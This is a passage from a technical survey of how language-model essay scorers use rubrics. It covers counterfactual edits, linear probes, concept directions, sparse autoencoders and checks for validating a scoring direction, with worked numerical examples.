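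Showing Mixtral graded responses made its rubrics much less like the human ones. For a question about how heating affects the movement of water molecules, Mixtral had written good rules before it was given graded responses, but with them it wrote rules such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating," which a student can satisfy by mentioning water molecules, without explaining anything. Wu and colleagues call this a shortcut, since students who use the right keywords usually also have the right explanation. For the school-day question, a similar rule might require only that the response mention sleep.

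They also conclude that closer agreement with human rubrics makes scoring more accurate, based on a rank correlation of .94 over only the six rows of the table. Going from no rubric to any rubric accounts for most of the improvement, while the fall in F1 from .66 to .35 reduced accuracy by just one point. Mixtral's best rubric gave better accuracy than the human one. Accuracy also varied widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

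The study aimed to uncover the rubrics that language models use when they score. But Mixtral wrote the rubrics in a separate prompt, so they don't show what rule it follows when it scores without one. The scoring experiment shows that Mixtral's scores depend on having a rubric in the prompt, but not whether it applied each rule as written, which is hard to judge when the rules are vague. In an example from *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), the human rubric for a German science question about guppies requires one scientific question about their coloring that refers to variation between individuals or sexes. The language model's version describes questions that are "often less precise and less in-depth".

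### How human tutors justify their grades

Comparing rationales with human reasons assumes that people know and report why they gave a mark. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined this assumption using 400 gradings of 100 narrative essays by 10 tutors. The tutors scored each essay on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and identified passages as evidence for particular criteria. The researchers then calculated how much of a grade they could reconstruct after removing parts of these records.

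Leaving out the criterion Description reduced the reconstructed score by an average of 34 percent, and leaving out Theme Depth reduced it by 23 percent. Removing evidence passages changed the score little. Talsania and colleagues conclude that the rubric assignments are essential for interpreting the score, whereas the passages may mostly be justifications that tutors added afterwards.

The formula guarantees much of this contrast. For a criterion $r$ with the set of cited passages $S$, it computes

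$$p = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\text{passages in } S} \frac{\text{mark for } r}{\text{maximum for } r}$$

and sets $p$ to 0 if there are no passages. The reconstructed score is a weighted sum of these values. Every passage contributes the same fraction, so the average doesn't depend on how many there are. A criterion with 3 marks out of 4 gets 0.75 with four passages and 0.75 with one. Deleting a passage can't matter until the last one goes, however strongly it influenced the tutor. The marks, on the other hand, have to matter, because the formula is built from them.

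The researchers describe these calculations as diagnostics of how tutors justify grades, not of what causes the grades. The raw counts of cited passages are more informative. One tutor cited four passages about the characters in an essay and gave a third of the available marks, but cited one passage for the theme of another essay and gave full marks. In a regression, the numbers of passages cited for the ten criteria explained only 16 percent of the variance in total scores. An explanation that cites more evidence therefore doesn't imply a higher mark, though one excellent or terrible passage could still have decided the mark. Testing this would require changing the passage and having the essay graded again.

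### Changing one criterion at a time

A counterfactual edit changes a response on one criterion and keeps everything else the same. If $x$ is the original response, $x'$ the edited one, and $f$ the scoring model, the edit changes the score by $f(x') - f(x)$. Computing this difference requires no access to the model's internals. The edit can target relevance or reasoning directly because a person who knows the rubric writes it.

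Replacing Response A with Response B changes the response on two criteria, the relevant fact and the reasoning, so it isn't such an edit. Under this rubric, no edit of Response A can remove the relevant fact and leave the reasoning intact. But an edit can keep the fact and remove the reasoning, as Response C below does by drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from the fact about body clocks. Response D replaces that fact with another relevant one.

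| Response | Edited sentence | Claim, fact, reasoning | Correct score | Crude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | "School lunches cost more because food prices rose." | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | "A later start would therefore let schools save money." | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | "School nights are short because teens stay awake." | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The crude model fails because its score never changes, but a score that does change may do so for the wrong reason. Response B is one word shorter than A, lacks "Teenagers", which is one of A's two words with more than eight letters, and repeats "school" from the first sentence. A model that rewards long words would give B a lower score without detecting any irrelevance.

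Response D controls for this because it matches B in length, number of long words and repetition of "school", but its fact is relevant. Suppose a model gives A 2.8, D 2.5 and B 1.3. The score drops 1.5 points from A to B, but it also drops 0.3 from A to D, where nothing in the rubric justifies a lower score. The 1.2-point difference between D and B is therefore better evidence that the model responds to relevance and the reasoning that depends on it. Several such pairs with different facts would be better still, because the responses in any single pair also differ in their particular words.

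Marking the edited response again on every criterion also helps. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which doesn't concern student essays, keeps an edited response only if the targeted criteria change and all the others stay the same. Under this rule, Response C can test reasoning alone, but Response B can only test the fact and the reasoning together. An agency could also make the reverse edit by repairing a weak response, which should then gain points. A model that lowers its score for any unfamiliar change would fail this check.

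### Essay scorers and eight kinds of edit

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) made the best-known use of this method on essays in *Beyond Agreement*. They read the rubrics of five English writing assessments, including TOEFL and IELTS, and found three shared qualities: correct language, complex language and good organization. They then made eight kinds of edit targeting these qualities. GPT-4 Turbo corrected errors and made the vocabulary and sentences simpler or more complex. Programs added spelling mistakes, agreement errors and swapped words, or shuffled sentences within paragraphs or across the whole essay.

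The table shows the average change in score for five of the edits on 1,100 TOEFL essays, which are scored from 1 to 5. BERT and DeBERTa were fine-tuned to score essays, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B received a prompt without example essays.

| Scoring model | QWK with raters | Errors corrected | Misspellings added | Language more complex | Language simpler | All sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
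| BERT | .74 | +1.03 | −0.92 | +0.42 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | .74 | +0.99 | −0.92 | +0.33 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4 | .38 | +0.92 | −0.80 | +0.66 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | .39 | +0.64 | −0.56 | +1.19 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In *Beyond Agreement*, BERT agreed with the raters far better than GPT-4 did, yet shuffling every sentence in an essay left BERT's scores almost unchanged. Close agreement with raters therefore doesn't show that a model is sensitive to the rubric, but a model can have both. After fine-tuning on a few hundred essays, GPT-3.5 came close to BERT's agreement, and Wang and colleagues report that it stayed sensitive to the rubric's qualities.

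They conclude that language models follow the rubrics more comprehensively than the fine-tuned scorers. The direction of the score changes supports this, but their sizes are harder to interpret. The spelling edit was heavy, misspelling 30 percent of the words in half the sentences, and there is no natural way to decide how much shuffling would be equally bad. The comparison also relies on whether scores move in the expected direction, with no new human marks to show how far they should move. Llama's scores rose by 1.19 when the language was made more complex, almost twice as much as when all the errors were corrected. This may mean that Llama gives too much credit for difficult words, not that it follows the rubric well.

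Wang and colleagues tried to keep other qualities constant. They based the complexity edits on essays with the errors already corrected, so that a simpler version wouldn't also gain from better spelling. They measured length, sentence structure, vocabulary and error density before and after each edit. Correcting errors hardly affected vocabulary or syntax, and making the language more complex left length and error density about the same.

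To check whether the edits preserved the content, they compared text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity to the original was .94 after error correction but only .76 after edits that made the language more complex. In one example, a student's plan to "open my own personal store" became a plan to "inaugurate my own boutique", which is a more specific kind of store. A higher score for that essay could partly reflect the new content.

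The same difficulty kept them from testing relevance to the prompt. They argue that one can edit language without affecting content, but new content inevitably brings new language. The change from A to B also brings new language along with new content. A control like Response D shows how much the score falls when similar wording comes with a relevant fact, although the language still isn't identical.

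The study also tested whether written feedback changes when an essay is edited. GPT-4 Turbo scored essays from another collection, by English learners in grades 8 to 12, and then wrote feedback on organization, language use and conventions. Three annotators compared the feedback on original and edited essays without seeing the essays. They could identify the edit in every pair where the language had been made more complex, in 68 percent of the pairs with added misspellings, and in only 20 percent of the pairs where all the sentences had been shuffled. The last result may mean that the feedback doesn't describe organization well, but Wang and colleagues suggest that it was because the model had already criticized the organization of many of the original essays. The sample was also small, with 200 pairs in total for the eight kinds of edit.

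### Why the same scores can come from different computations

Suppose a scoring model gives A and D a 3, C a 2 and B a 1, as the rubric requires. It could still be relying on words about sleep, which replacing A with B did not rule out. Changing the middle sentence to "Some teenagers study sleep because biology classes require it" would test for this, because the new sentence keeps the topic words but does not support a later start. A model that relies on those words would still give the point.

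Each new edit rules out only the alternatives that someone has thought of. A model that passes all of these tests may still work in more than one way. It could use a single internal measure of relevance for every question, or a separate set of learned patterns for each topic. Both would produce the same scores on the edited responses.

An edit can also miss something the model does represent. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the pooled vectors for Responses A and B, the regression head gives

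$$\hat{s}_B - \hat{s}_A = w \cdot (v_B - v_A)$$

This difference is zero whenever $v_B - v_A$ is at right angles to $w$, even if $v_B - v_A$ is large. The layers below may encode that the fact about lunches is irrelevant, while the head doesn't use this information and gives both responses a 3. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell this model from one that never encoded the irrelevance. The first might need only a new head, while the second would need more training in the layers below. The developer has to examine the activations to tell them apart, and can again use pairs such as B and D to test a proposed concept direction.

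## How directions in a model's feature space are found

Subtracting Response A's pooled vector from Response B's gives a direction in activation space, $v_B - v_A$, but it reflects every difference between the two responses, including lunches, sleep and word length. To find a direction for relevance alone, researchers can compare many responses that differ in relevance. They can also look for regularities in the activations first and then work out what each one represents. Both approaches assume that a quality like relevance corresponds to a direction.

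### Why a quality might correspond to a direction

For the score itself, the assumption is true by construction, because the regression head multiplies the pooled vector by its weights $w$, so the score rises steadily along $w$. The layers below also multiply vectors by learned weights, which makes a quality that increases along a line easy to detect. Networks may therefore tend to store information in a form that is easy to retrieve, although Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) call this explanation largely speculative in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

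According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so the same step changes the gender in both pairs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version, in which an activation $h$ is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes:

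$$h = \sum_i c_i$$

If the vector for Response A encodes a claim, a relevant fact and the topic of sleep, then making the fact irrelevant should remove the component for the relevant fact and leave the other two unchanged.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. A quality of writing might not fit a line either. If raters want essays that are neither too short nor too long, the best ones lie in the middle of the length direction.

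The weak version has the opposite problem, because nothing can refute it. Whenever a quality turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. For inputs $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with activations $h(x)$ and correct labels $y(x)$, a feature counts as linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

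$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\ell\bigl(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\bigr)\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the prediction error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error one is willing to accept. So "the model represents relevance" becomes a claim about, say, the eighth layer of one scoring model on answers to the school-day question.

This definition concerns recoverability, which is how well the quality can be predicted from the activations. Lee and colleagues treat whether later layers use the quality as a separate question, because a probe's success can't show whether they do.

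The result can also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear predictors distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers instead used them to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99 percent. A failed search for "good evidence" in a scoring model might likewise mean that the model represents evidence using different categories from the rubric's.

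### Directions from scored responses

Supervised methods start from responses that someone has already labeled for the quality of interest. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the activations of high-scoring essays average (4, 3) and those of low-scoring essays (1, −1).

The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

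$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{high}} - \bar{a}_{\text{low}}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a new essay's activation onto $u$ measures how far the essay lies along that direction. An essay at (2, 1) projects to $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. The high-scoring average projects to 4.8 and the low-scoring one to −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3, so this essay falls slightly on the low-scoring side. An essay at (6, −2) also projects to 2.0, because differences at right angles to $u$ don't change the projection.

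A regression probe uses all the marks instead of two groups. It is a small linear model that predicts the score from the activation while the language model stays fixed. The ridge version adds a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small. If the rows of $X$ are the activations and $y$ holds the scores, the weights are

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

and $\hat{w}$, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction.

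Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To find one, researchers train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from other examples. If the classifier's boundary is $w \cdot a + b = 0$, the concept activation vector is $w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the concept's side. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) counts this method as a linear probe.

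These methods can give different directions for the same data. Suppose that the essays within each group have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first axis is then a noisy indicator of the score. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each component of $d$ by the variance along that axis and gets (3/9, 4/1), or about (0.08, 1.00) when scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two unit directions is their dot product, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between this direction and that of $d$ is about 0.85.

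Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, made this comparison on language models that judge other models' answers. They looked for directions for seven biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers with academic-looking citations, which could also distort essay scores. They gave the judge each answer with and without a cue that leaves its content unchanged, and used only pairs in which the cue clearly changed the score. Three of their methods summarized the shifts between paired activations, and three used classifiers. The directions had cosines of at least 0.91 within each group, but only 0.55 to 0.65 between the groups. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would have far lower cosines, but a cosine of 0.6 still means an angle of 53 degrees. Xu and colleagues also estimate that each bias occupies three to five dimensions, so any single direction would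 describe only part of it.

The direction can also depend on which opposite is chosen. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed differences of means for 1,036 concepts from stories that a language model had written in contrasting pairs. They define each direction by its pair, because a concept has more than one opposite. The opposite of a relevant fact could be an irrelevant fact, a false one or no fact at all, and each might give a different direction.

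They also measured how many examples a direction needs. With eight stories on each side, the direction separated new stories fairly well. Given one story of each kind, it ranked them correctly 81 to 93 percent of the time in the median case. But a direction needs many more examples before it is stable enough to compare with others. Two directions from separate sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, which rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side.

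### Linear probes for essay traits

In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to the ASAP essays and to trait scores that other researchers had added. They used six language models without any fine-tuning. They gave each model the writing task, an essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay from a particular perspective, such as organization, then recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 separate ridge probes. They always trained the probes on essays from seven of the eight writing prompts and tested them on the eighth.

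For Qwen3-8B, the best linear probes reached an average QWK of 0.654 over the eight prompts. Chi and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with a hidden layer of 256 units, which reached 0.554. The gap varied widely by trait. It was small for holistic scores (0.709 compared with 0.689), but for organization the linear probe reached 0.590 and the nonlinear one 0.296.

Chi and colleagues take the linear probe's better performance as a sign that the models encode traits linearly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a network with a hidden layer can also imitate a linear probe. If the network does much worse, the likely cause is its training, and it may have fitted peculiarities of the seven training prompts that didn't carry over to the eighth. The result does show that the linear probe transfers better to a new writing prompt.

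The absolute figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best head by its results on the test essays. If all 1,024 heads had a true QWK of 0.60 and chance moved each result independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best head would reach about 0.66 on average. Real heads process the same essays, so their errors are related, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results don't prove an advantage over the earlier essay scorers they compared, the best of which reached 0.597. The comparison between the two kinds of probe is less affected, as long as the best head for each was chosen from the same set.

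The wording of the input also mattered. Removing the instruction to evaluate the essay lowered Llama 2's average from 0.652 to 0.541, and removing the writing task lowered it to 0.576. A direction found by such a probe is therefore specific to the model and the wording of its input, so a testing agency that rewrites its scoring prompt would have to find the direction again.

A probe can also recover a quality that the model's own output doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested language models as judges on pairs of answers in which the more polished answer is often the worse one. Averaged over 50 judges, their verdicts agreed with people on 45.6 percent of the pairs, which is below chance, while a probe on the judges' activations agreed on 84.6 percent. This resembles the scoring model that encodes irrelevance but whose head doesn't use it.

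The direction a probe finds also depends on who supplied the labels. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained probes on small language models to predict a larger model's evaluation scores, so the resulting directions represent quality as the larger model scores it, which may differ from human judgment.

### A direction for more than two marks

The difference of means needs two groups, but essays can get many different marks. Chi and colleagues extend it by taking the difference for every pair of marks and adding up the results. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activation of essays with mark $i$, the direction for a trait under one writing prompt is

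$$d = \sum_{i<j} (\bar{a}_j - \bar{a}_i), \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

For marks from 0 to 3, the six differences add up to $-3\bar{a}_0 - \bar{a}_1 + \bar{a}_2 + 3\bar{a}_3$. The extreme marks have the largest weights, and the number of essays with each mark doesn't affect the weights. If only five essays got a 0, their average is unreliable but still has a weight of −3. With three possible marks, the middle one has a weight of zero, so adding essays with a middle mark to the two-dimensional example would leave the direction at (0.6, 0.8), whatever their activations were.

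The researchers then compared the trait directions under each prompt, using the head with the highest average QWK across traits. On five of the eight prompts, the average cosine similarity between traits was above 0.8 for all three models. On the other three, it ranged from about 0.6 to more than 0.85, depending on the model.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's text doesn't match the captions of the two panels that show them. The first panel compares traits under the same prompt according to the text, but prompts for the same trait according to its caption. The text's description of the 0.8 is probably still correct, since a figure for a single prompt has to be an average over that prompt's traits. But the mismatch makes it hard to check the comparison between the panels, and the text's account of that comparison is self-contradictory.

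### Why trait directions look alike

A cosine above 0.8 between the directions for organization and conventions has at least four possible explanations. The model may not distinguish the two criteria, the criteria may be correlated in student writing, the raters may have confused them, or the model may have a general measure of quality alongside its measures of the separate criteria.

Related criteria alone can produce such a figure. A model might represent the two qualities separately, with organization on the first axis and conventions on the second, each either 0 or 1. Of 100 essays, 40 are good at both, 40 at neither, 10 only at organization and 10 only at conventions. The well-organized essays average (1, 0.8) and the others (0, 0.2), so the difference of means for organization is (1, 0.6). The same calculation for conventions gives (0.6, 1). The cosine between these two directions is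 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88, even though the model's axes are at right angles.

In this imaginary model, if the two qualities correlate at $r$ and half the essays are good at each, the cosine is

$$\frac{2r}{1 + r^2}$$

which gives 0.88 for the example's correlation of 0.6. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by an independent researcher, reports average correlations of .54 to .74 between the trait scores that individual ASAP raters gave on two of the prompts. With these values, the formula gives cosines from 0.84 to 0.96. Real activations are much more complicated, but Chi and colleagues' high cosines don't require a model that confuses the traits. A regression probe would do better in this example, because it would recover the two axes exactly.

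The correlations between criterion scores may come partly from the halo effect, in which a rater's liking for an essay raises all of its scores. They may also reflect real ability, since students who organize well may punctuate well too, so researchers first try to remove real differences in ability. They use a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then estimate the halo from the correlation that remains between a rater's errors on different criteria.

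This estimate isn't very stable. Sunkavalli got values from .00 to .26 for the ASAP raters when fitting the model to human scores alone, and .36 to .59 for the same raters when language models' scores were included. In the second analysis, the more affected of the two human raters on each prompt showed at least as much halo as any language model. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved language models' halo on a set of Portuguese essays, which suggests that seeing all the criteria together contributes to it.

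The third possibility is a general quality signal inside the model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a single direction in the middle to late layers of language-model judges that, without training, recovers much the same judgment as a trained probe. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in model outputs. When language models gave only a holistic score, that score correlated strongly with human scores for individual aspects of writing, sometimes more strongly than the models' own scores for those aspects. As the paper notes, this could again reflect real correlations or a halo effect in the human scores.

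Edited essays help narrow this down because the researcher chooses which criterion changes and does not need raters' trait scores. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, started with 26 high-scoring essays by Taiwanese college students. A language model made each essay worse on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 versions. For 25 small and medium-sized language models, the researchers then subtracted the average activation of the damaged essays from that of the originals. The table shows some of the cosines between the resulting directions for different criteria.

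| Pair of criteria | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Argument relevance and grammar | −0.10 |
| Argument relevance and cohesion | 0.08 |
| Cohesion and grammar | 0.39 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 0.49 |
| Cohesion and vocabulary | 0.61 |
| Grammar and spelling | 1.00 |

Most of these values are well below the 0.8 that Chi and colleagues found, although the models, essays and parts of the network also differ. The lower values would be expected if much of the earlier similarity came from traits that rise and fall together across essays. The result in the last row may be due more to the edits than to the models, since a misspelled word can also look like a wrong verb form.

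Each of these directions is estimated from only 5 to 12 pairs of essays, and the figures are corrected for the resulting noise. Without the correction, the criteria would look more distinct than they are, because two noisy estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1, as with the sets of eight stories.

Criteria with separate directions can still share a signal. Moving the activations along one criterion's direction changed scores about as much as moving them along another's. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the models or from a halo effect in the human ratings that the models reproduce. The essays they used had only holistic human scores, so they couldn't compare the two explanations.

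### Directions found without labels

Supervised methods can find only qualities that someone has thought to label. Unsupervised methods receive the activations without scores or criteria. The oldest is principal component analysis, which looks for the direction along which the activations vary most:

$$u_1 = \underset{\lVert u \rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_i \bigl(u \cdot (a_i - \bar{a})\bigr)^2$$

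The second component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

The direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with quality. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that essays about sleep and essays about money lie far apart along (0.8, −0.6). This direction would become the first component, but it wouldn't help predict the score because it is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). In Xu and colleagues' judges, the components that covered more than 80 percent of the variance did not separate biased from unbiased inputs. The method worked when they applied it to the differences between two versions of the same answer, because subtraction removes the content that both versions share. But those differences come from labeled pairs, so the analysis was no longer fully unsupervised.

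A sparse autoencoder allows many more directions than the activation has dimensions, but uses only a few for each input. The idea is that a collection of texts covers a huge number of concepts, while any single sentence contains few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe a common version, which first turns an activation $x$ into a long list $z$ and then reconstructs the activation from it:

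$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Each number in $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction.

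If two of these directions were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the autoencoder could represent the essay at (2, 1) as 2 times the first plus 1 times the second. The linear representation hypothesis describes this kind of sum of concept vectors. If the hypothesis fails for some quality, the autoencoder may split that quality across several features or miss it.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly with concepts that people already know. In a comparison Peng and colleagues describe, covering 113 classification tasks such as deciding whether a tweet is happy, classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did no better than those that used the original activations. One reason is that the reconstruction loses information. Peng and colleagues argue that the method is more useful for finding concepts nobody has listed. For an agency that wants a direction for "relevant fact", a plain probe trained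 on labeled responses is therefore the better choice. A sparse autoencoder might reveal that a scoring model rewards something no one suspected, like the word "homesickness" in the ASAP scorers.

Researchers have begun to build such features into reward models, which predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Like many scoring models, these end in a head that outputs one number. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts the autoencoder inside the model, so each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features related to people's preferences and trains a small head on their directions. An essay scorer of this kind could report that one feature added 0.4 points and another subtracted 0.2. This would be closer to a rubric than points for single words are, but only if someone could say what each feature represents.

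### Naming a feature afterwards

A direction found by an unsupervised method has no label. To label it, researchers usually collect texts in which the feature is strongest and others in which it is weak, show both sets to a language model, and ask what the strong ones have in common. To check the answer, they have a language model mark new texts for the proposed concept, and they measure how well these marks match the feature's values.

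The strongest examples of a feature often share more than one property. Suppose they all give a relevant fact, mention sleep and contain "therefore". A language model could name the feature "supported reasoning", but "contains *therefore*" would fit every example equally well. Choosing between the names requires responses that fit one but not the other, and the examples may not include any. Response B would help, because it contains "therefore" without the support.

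A feature's name can also be too broad. Someone who reads "relevant facts" will assume that the feature responds to relevant facts in general, but the top examples show only where it responds, not where it fails to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in an autoencoder with about a million features. They had GPT-4.1 mini write new texts similar to each feature's examples and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts do not explain these results, since people judged 79 percent of the new texts that did not activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 percent for real examples.

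Only about 6 percent of these features did this badly, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The problem also grows with the size of the autoencoder. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature responds to some inputs in place of a more general one. A feature for mathematics may stop responding to algebra once there is a separate feature for algebra. In a scoring model, a feature named "cites evidence" could fail to respond to statistics for the same reason, and a developer who relied on the name would wrongly conclude that the model does not use numerical evidence.

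Feature names are even less reliable when researchers start with the name they want. *SAFER* (2025) looked for safety features in a reward model by selecting those that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated each feature's relevance to safety, and the researchers labeled those with the top rating as safety-related. The selection ties the features to the preferences in the data, but the rating shows only that the label is plausible. An agency that asked a language model which features relate to "organization" would probably also get a convincing list, and the names could mislead as much as Hemenway and Wolfe's "cohesion strength".

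## How to check a direction against a scoring criterion

Suppose a developer compares the activations of well-organized and badly organized essays, computes a direction from the difference and calls it "organization". The name may be wrong. The direction could track essay length instead or work for only one writing prompt, or the scoring model may not use it to compute the score. No single test rules out all of these problems, so the developer needs several.

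| Test | What failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Predict raters' criterion scores for new responses | This layer doesn't encode the criterion along this line, or the raters' scores are too noisy |
| Compare with shuffled scores and random directions | The result comes from chance or from the probe's flexibility |
| Separate the criterion from length and other traits | The direction stands for something that accompanies the criterion |
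| Apply the direction to a new prompt | The direction depends on the topic |
| Measure influence on the score | The model encodes the quality but doesn't score by it |
| Edit one criterion | The direction follows a correlated quality |
| Remove the direction or shift activations along it | The score doesn't depend on it, or the removal was incomplete |
| Have raters name it without seeing the label | The label is wrong or too broad |

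The early tests need only activations and scores that raters have already given. The later tests need gradients, rewritten responses or more of the raters' time, so it makes sense to run them only on directions that pass the early tests.

### Predicting criterion scores for new responses

The developer takes responses that were not used to find the direction, projects their activations onto it and correlates the results with the raters' organization scores. Disagreement between raters limits how high this correlation can be. In the first Pearson study, the raters' QWK for paragraph organization was .518, so the square-root rule used earlier gives a ceiling of about .72. A correlation of .60 would be about five sixths of that maximum.

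If the correlation is low, the model may not encode organization, it may encode it in a form that no single line fits, or the developer may have picked the wrong layer. Huang and colleagues tried to predict holistic scores from every layer of 25 language models. The last layer's $R^2$ was typically about two thirds of the best layer's, and in 14 of 75 combinations of model and writing task, its predictions were worse than giving every response the average score. A developer who examined only the last layer would have missed information in earlier layers. But searching many layers can turn up a high correlation by chance, so the developer has to choose the layer on one set of responses and report the result on another. Chi and colleagues didn't do this when they picked their best attention heads.

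### Shuffled scores and random directions

A flexible probe can learn labels unrelated to the quality it is meant to detect. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They then trained identical probes on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, reached 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task.

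Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the second. Both probes do equally well on the real task, but the second could have done so largely by memorizing words. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but 5.4 points less selective, so the two measures rank the layers in opposite order.

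*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, repeated the control task on a random model and found much lower accuracy, so the control result depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a controlled baseline but objects that the control task is unlike natural language. For example, the task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb.

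The method also needs changing for essays because, unlike words, they don't recur. A probe trained on a random score for each essay can't learn anything that helps with new essays, however flexible it is. Shuffled scores are still useful for measuring how well the best of many layers would do by chance. Huang and colleagues shuffled the holistic scores 1,000 times and corrected for the number of layers. The best layer beat chance in all 25 models on the longest writing task and in 22 on the middle-length one, but in only 9 on the shortest, which had 21 responses.

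A more specific control can test whether a probe relies on length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, because its probes could have predicted success from an activation's position in the text alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between activations and labels. The real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases.

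One could shuffle organization scores among essays of about the same length. A probe trained on the shuffled scores can still learn that longer essays score higher. If a probe trained on the real scores predicts them no better than this control predicts the shuffled ones, it probably captures little more than length.

Random directions provide another baseline. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often have to compute a concept activation vector several times, with different random examples for comparison, before they can call an influence statistically significant. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That is 0.22 in a layer with 20 dimensions and 0.02 in one with 2,048, so a cosine of 0.2 is well above chance only in the larger layer.

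### Separating organization from length

Suppose the projections onto the "organization" direction correlate .60 with the raters' organization scores and .80 with essay length, and that organization and length correlate .70 with each other. The partial correlation shows how much of the .60 remains when length is held constant:

$$r = \frac{.60 - .80 \times .70}{\sqrt{(1 - .80^2)(1 - .70^2)}} = \frac{.04}{.43} \approx .09$$

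A direction that measured only length, with some noise, would correlate .80 × .70 = .56 with organization. That leaves only .04 of the observed correlation to explain, which rescales to a partial correlation of .09. With 100 essays, the standard error is about .10, so the true value could easily be zero, and "length" would be a better name for this direction.

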